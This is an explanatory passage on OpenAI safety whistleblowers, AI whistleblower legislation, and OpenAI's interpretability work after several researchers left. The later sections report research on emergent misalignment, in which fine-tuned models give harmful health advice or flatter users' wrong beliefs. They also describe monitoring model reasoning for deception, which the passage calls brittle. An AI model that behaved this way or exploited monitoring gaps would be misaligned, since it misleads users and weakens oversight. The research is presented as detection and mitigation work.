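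Saunders' most specific criticism of OpenAI's releases was that the company often told customers when it would ship a product and only afterwards settled how much safety work to do, a decision he called "subject to office politics". Toner similarly said that OpenAI had launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event that might have upstaged it, and that people inside OpenAI had raised concerns about whether the company could fully carry out its safety commitments in time. The Washington Post had reported that OpenAI finished the safety tests in a week. OpenAI replied that it took "no shortcuts in our safety process", according to The Decoder's report on the hearing.

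OpenAI also pointed to its board's Safety and Security Committee, which could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) mentioned this power again the following February. The power is a check on OpenAI if the committee is willing to use it, but it doesn't contradict what Saunders said about how the company picks its release dates. When Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether Altman had described OpenAI's safety testing accurately to the Senate, Toner said that one could characterize it that way, but for her the question was how much testing is enough and who decides.

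Saunders got some support two years later from David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. Robinson resigned and wrote in The Atlantic in October 2026 that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson worked much more closely on the releases than Saunders had, so his account is stronger evidence on this subject, though it cannot confirm what happened on the launches Saunders had in mind.

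### The "Right to Warn" letter and SB 1047

Saunders wanted Congress to make it safe and easy for insiders to report problems. He asked for a clear point of contact in government, and for legal protection that would apply when a company imposed a risk on society without breaking any law. Toner explained that because few laws cover AI development, many of the practices that worry employees are legal, and existing whistleblower protections may not apply.

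He also asked for mandatory third-party testing before and after a product's release, with shared results, and for an independent oversight organization like the one Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed. He favored adding requirements only once tests showed that a model had dangerous capabilities. He answered the objection that regulation would hold back innovation by arguing that a large disaster would do more damage, as Chernobyl had done to nuclear power.

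To his written testimony Saunders attached "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published in June 2024. It asked AI companies, rather than lawmakers, to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish critics by withholding economic benefits they have already earned.
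2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organization.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let people raise concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

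OpenAI had stopped enforcing most of its non-disparagement agreements a few weeks before the letter appeared, which partly met the first principle. The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept. The signers agreed that employees should first use an anonymous channel once an adequate one exists, but wanted them to remain free to go public until then. Each employee would then have to judge which secrets are about risk.

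Saunders had already tried to influence legislation in California. On 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose SB 1047, his AI safety bill. The next day Saunders and Kokotajlo sent their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) to the governor, Gavin Newsom, and the leaders of both legislative chambers. The bill would have made developers publish a safety protocol and protected employees who warned the state's attorney general about severe risks. Saunders and Kokotajlo argued that the bill mostly required what OpenAI had already promised to do voluntarily. They also listed the company's past failings, including that GPT-4 was released prematurely in India, in violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures. Toner later told the Senate that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had gone ahead with that release without approval from the two companies' joint safety board.

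An OpenAI spokesperson said the company strongly disagreed with the "mischaracterization of our position", according to Digital Trends' *Former OpenAI researchers call out company regulatory hypocrisy*. The company argued that federal rules would serve innovation better than a patchwork of state laws. A year later, in a letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned that such a patchwork could slow innovation "without improving safety". The cost of complying with many different state laws is a reasonable concern, but it supports federal rules only if Congress will pass some, and Saunders and Kokotajlo thought it wouldn't. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, twelve days after the hearing.

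### Legislation since the hearing

Newsom signed a narrower California law, SB 53, in September 2025. It protects employees who disclose safety risks only if the risk is "catastrophic", meaning that it could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Many of the risks that Saunders wanted employees to be able to report would fall below that threshold.

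The federal proposal closest to his request is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay. Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar, who all took part in the 2024 hearing, are among the sponsors, but this doesn't show that Saunders' testimony led to the bill. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley's office gave a different reason for it, the chilling effect of AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements.

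The bill was still in its first committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass, that would add nearly identical protections and extend them to contractors. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to act. A bipartisan House bill from October 2026 would instead protect whistleblowers at any company under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Office of Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026).

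Members of Congress have also proposed more government oversight of the models themselves. A June 2026 House bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Another bill, unveiled after the attack on Hugging Face, would let the government restrict or shut down risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026).

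Employees who want to speak up still depend heavily on their company's goodwill. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired the week before, wrote to its safety oversight bodies that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). This is only one side of a dispute, and the three denied being the source of a leak to the press. But they also wrote that until then OpenAI had encouraged its staff to disagree openly and consult outside experts, a much better picture of the company than the one Saunders gave the Senate.

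## OpenAI's interpretability research after they left

In August 2024, three months after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, Kokotajlo told Goldman that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at the company remained. He thought those who left hadn't coordinated their exits but were "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products.

Kokotajlo's count is weak evidence of how many interpretability researchers left. He was counting from outside the company, and his figure of 30 people included everyone who worked on the long-term risks of AGI. Saunders had managed a team of four, so the loss of 14 people could have included all of that team or none of it.

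Goldman's list of people who left includes Wu and Steven Bills, first author of the 2023 neuron paper. Nick Cammarata, who had the idea behind that paper, has also left and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. With Saunders gone too, OpenAI had lost four of the people who did most to create its neuron-explanation method.

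OpenAI's June 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders had nine authors: Sutskever, Leike, Wu, Leo Gao, Gabriel Goh, Alec Radford, Tom Dupré la Tour, Rajan Troll and Henk Tillman. Gao is the only one of them who also cowrote *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, another large interpretability project, which OpenAI published in November 2025. His coauthors on it were Achyuta Rajaram, Jacob Coxon, Soham Govande, Bowen Baker and Dan Mossing.

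Eight of the nine 2024 authors are missing from the November 2025 paper, but this overstates the turnover, because researchers also drop off an author list when they work on something else. Dupré la Tour, the second author in 2024, is one of the eight, yet he published interpretability research for OpenAI 18 days later. The acknowledgments thank Goh, Troll, Radford and Wu, but don't show where any of them worked. Wu was at Anthropic by January 2025, according to the affiliations in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review he co-wrote.

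Mossing is not on the 2024 list, but he had already worked on the neuron paper and was the first-named contributor to the Transformer Debugger. In an undated profile for MATS, a mentoring program for AI safety researchers, he writes that he leads OpenAI's interpretability team (MATS's *Dan Mossing*). OpenAI therefore kept at least three experienced researchers: Mossing, Dupré la Tour, and Gao, who had run most of the autoencoder experiments.

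### Sparse circuits

The autoencoder project had tried to untangle the concepts inside a model after training. For the November 2025 paper, Gao and his new co-authors trained models that were less tangled from the start. In an ordinary, or dense, model, each neuron connects to thousands of others through weights, which set how strongly one neuron affects another. The team forced most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections and the model was less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

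They trained small transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept the weights that were largest in magnitude in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and lowered the share they kept over roughly the first half of training, until only about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. The 2024 autoencoders had used much the same rule on activations instead of weights.

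The next step was to find the circuit for a given task. The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. They then searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do each task, where a node is a single neuron or one of the channels that carry information into and out of each layer. Each node $i$ has a learned switch $\tau_i$, which either leaves its activation $x_i$ alone or replaces it with its average over the training data, $\bar{x}_i$:

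$$x_i \mapsto \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } \tau_i > 0 \\ \bar{x}_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A node stuck at its average carries no information about the prompt, so this amounts to deleting it. The search adjusts the switches to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + c\,k,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the model's error on the task, $k$ is the number of nodes left on and $c$ is the price of keeping one. The team usually looked for the smallest circuit with an error of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

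One of the tasks is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind. Another takes a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The model then predicts the matching mark.

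The circuit still did the task almost perfectly when the team fixed every other node at its average. When they deleted only the circuit, the model did much worse.

To see whether sparsity had helped, Gao and colleagues ran the same search on a dense model that predicted code about as well. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at the same accuracy. The comparison did not hold computing power equal, since a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as a dense model that performs equally well.

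People may not understand a circuit even if it is small, so the team spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. The most convincing result came from a task in which the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. They found that the model estimates the nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far.

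If that is right, the model should make mistakes on long lists. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. After 10 tokens, a list inside a list averages 2/10, or 0.2, while a simple list averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, the list inside a list averages 0.05, and the model should treat it as a simple one. The complete model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The team could also cause the sparse model to make mistakes by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list.

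This is much better evidence than OpenAI had for its 2023 neuron explanations, which failed a causal test by outside researchers. The new explanation predicted an error that nobody had built into the task. But the team had to clean up the bracket circuit somewhat by hand, and could only partly explain the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type.

Gao and colleagues also acknowledged that replacing activations with averages is an imperfect test of whether a circuit reflects what the model does. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up on the same kind of model, cites a critique of the circuits with the phrase "may be interpretable yet unfaithful" in its title. An unfaithful circuit gets the right answers but computes them differently from the full model.

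The larger problem is scale. Gao and colleagues wrote that sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities" because they are inefficient to train and run. The researchers also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas GPT-2 XL, the subject of the 2023 paper, had about 1.5 billion weights. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) described both problems as unsolved.

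Gao, who posts on LessWrong as leogao, has since called the figure of 100 to 1,000 "quite pessimistic", because the team had concentrated on making the method work at all. He still doubted that the method would ever match ordinary training. He says he is aiming for a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, which he thinks could help researchers develop a general theory of how such systems think (leogao (2025), *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*).

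The team also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, it became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. If bridges worked on large models, researchers could study one important behavior, such as deception, without having to build a sparse model that did everything. Nobody has shown this yet, and the dense model in these tests had only four layers.

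### Persona features and misaligned answers

OpenAI's researchers continued to study large models, and in June 2025 they published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as incorrect health advice, starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with about 2 million latents on GPT-4o and compared the model's activations before and after the bad training. They selected the latents that had changed most, then turned each one up or down, a technique called steering, while another model graded the answers. Some of the latents that had become more active corresponded to misaligned "personas", and steering with them changed how often the model misbehaved. Training the model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to realign it. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful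 assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined latents that had become less active and found several linked to a helpful assistant's behavior.

This method has two weaknesses. The latents that change most needn't be the ones that cause the behavior, and the researcher needs a well-behaved version of the model for comparison. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, proposed a method that needs only the misbehaving model. They took pairs of answers to the same prompt, one good and one bad, and estimated how much each latent had contributed to each answer. For latent $i$ at token $t$, the estimate is

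$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar{a})\cdot d_i\big).$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's direction, $a_t$ is the model's activations at that token, and $\bar{a}$ is their average over many prompts. The gradient $g_t$ measures how a small change in the activations affects the model's loss on the answer, which is lower when the answer is likelier. If $g_t \cdot d_i$ is −0.5 and the activations along the latent's direction are 4 above their average, the estimate is 2, meaning that the latent made the answer considerably more likely. A latent that was no more active than usual gets zero, even if it could have had a strong effect. Subtracting each latent's score for the good answer from its score for the bad answer identifies the latents that pushed the model towards the bad one. The Transformer Debugger had ranked a model's components in much the same way in 2024.

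Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method with 35 pairs of answers on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, and with 148 pairs on a model that sometimes wrongly endorsed users' beliefs. In both cases, the top 100 latents included more that could steer a model towards or away from the bad behavior than the older method had found. The same latent ranked highest in both. It was associated with words such as "outrage" and "screaming", and turning it up in a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. They called it the "provocative" feature and had not expected it to be behind both problems.

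This is arguably closer to the kind of discovery Leike had hoped for than the team's work in 2023 and 2024 was. But he also wanted interpretability to catch a model that was hiding something, and in both experiments the researchers already knew that the model misbehaved and had examples of it.

The work also shows that the interpretability researchers still had access to the internals of one of OpenAI's main products. Their autoencoder had 2 million latents, an eighth as many as the one built for GPT-4 in 2024. That could reflect a smaller budget, but 2 million may have been enough for what they wanted to do.

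### Monitoring written reasoning

During this work, OpenAI also monitored its models' chains of thought, the reasoning that newer models write out before they answer. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), which announced the November paper, the company called this monitoring "immediately useful" because the reasoning seemed informative about behavior such as deception. It said mechanistic interpretability had so far been less immediately useful, and called its sparse models "a very ambitious bet".

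This suggests that OpenAI relies on written reasoning for near-term safety and treats the study of model internals as a longer-term project. That order is reasonable because a monitor can already read a frontier model's reasoning, whereas the sparse circuits explain how a tiny model closes quotation marks. But written reasoning lacks the independence that Leike valued in interpretability, since it depends on what the model writes. OpenAI acknowledged this when it called relying fully on chains of thought "a brittle strategy".

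The departures alone do not explain this order of priorities. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, after all four had left. The Superalignment team might well have put more effort into reading chains of thought if it had been able to work with models that produced them.

OpenAI's interpretability researchers disagree about how practical the work should be. According to his profile, Mossing is most interested in "simple, practical interpretability approaches" aimed at making models safer. In December 2025, Gao argued for trying to understand networks completely in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, and stressed that he was not speaking for the team. He compared cruder methods to debugging software by printing occasional values, which can mislead a programmer in ways a proper debugger would immediately correct. He also argued that a safety method is more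 likely to keep working on future models if researchers know why it works.

One commenter replied that full understanding was unattainable because no person could hold all the detail of an AI system in their head. Gao had already acknowledged that it might not be possible, and he suggested an interpretable GPT-1, a model from 2018, as a modest next target.

### The team in 2026

The team still existed in March 2026, when OpenAI advertised for another researcher to join it (OpenAI, *Researcher, Interpretability*, 2026). The advertisement mentioned "engineering models to have more understandable representations", which Gao's group had been doing. The sparse circuits paper appeared that year at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Mossing is the team's last publicly known leader. There seems to be no report that he or Gao has left, but the latest dated evidence that either was on the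 team is from December 2025, and OpenAI doesn't publish a list of its members.

The management above OpenAI's interpretability researchers has changed repeatedly. In 2026 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left as OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the merger would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches (The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*). Critics said a safety team inside the research organization would have less power to delay a product. OpenAI had made a similar move in 2024, and it disbanded another safety group, the Mission Alignment team, in February 2026.

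The evidence is fairly strong that the research survived because its main experimenters stayed. Gao, Dupré la Tour and Mossing all published substantial work in 2025 that grew directly out of the autoencoders and the debugger. Sutskever and Leike's documented role in the 2024 paper was leadership. Kokotajlo told Goldman that researchers faced a "chilling effect" when they tried to publish on the risks of AGI, but interpretability seems to have been less affected, since the sparse circuits team released its models and code along with its paper.

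It is also plausible that the research would have been bigger had the four stayed. OpenAI lost people who had managed interpretability projects as well as run experiments, and their team had a vague claim to the promised computing power. Interpretability had also been part of a team co-led by the company's chief scientist, whereas MATS lists Mossing as a "member of technical staff". Sutskever's backing probably helped little after November 2023, though, if he no longer had access to the team's work. In *An Alien Mind*, his successor, Pachocki (2026), called for stronger safeguards, and the essay's first section is headed "Intellect we don't fully understand". This suggests that senior concern about the problem continued after Sutskever left, but the essay doesn't show how many researchers or chips the interpretability team gets.

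The best evidence that OpenAI's leaders wanted more interpretability capacity than they had is their talks with Goodfire in the summer of 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times about a possible acquisition or partnership, as staff tried to work out how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.
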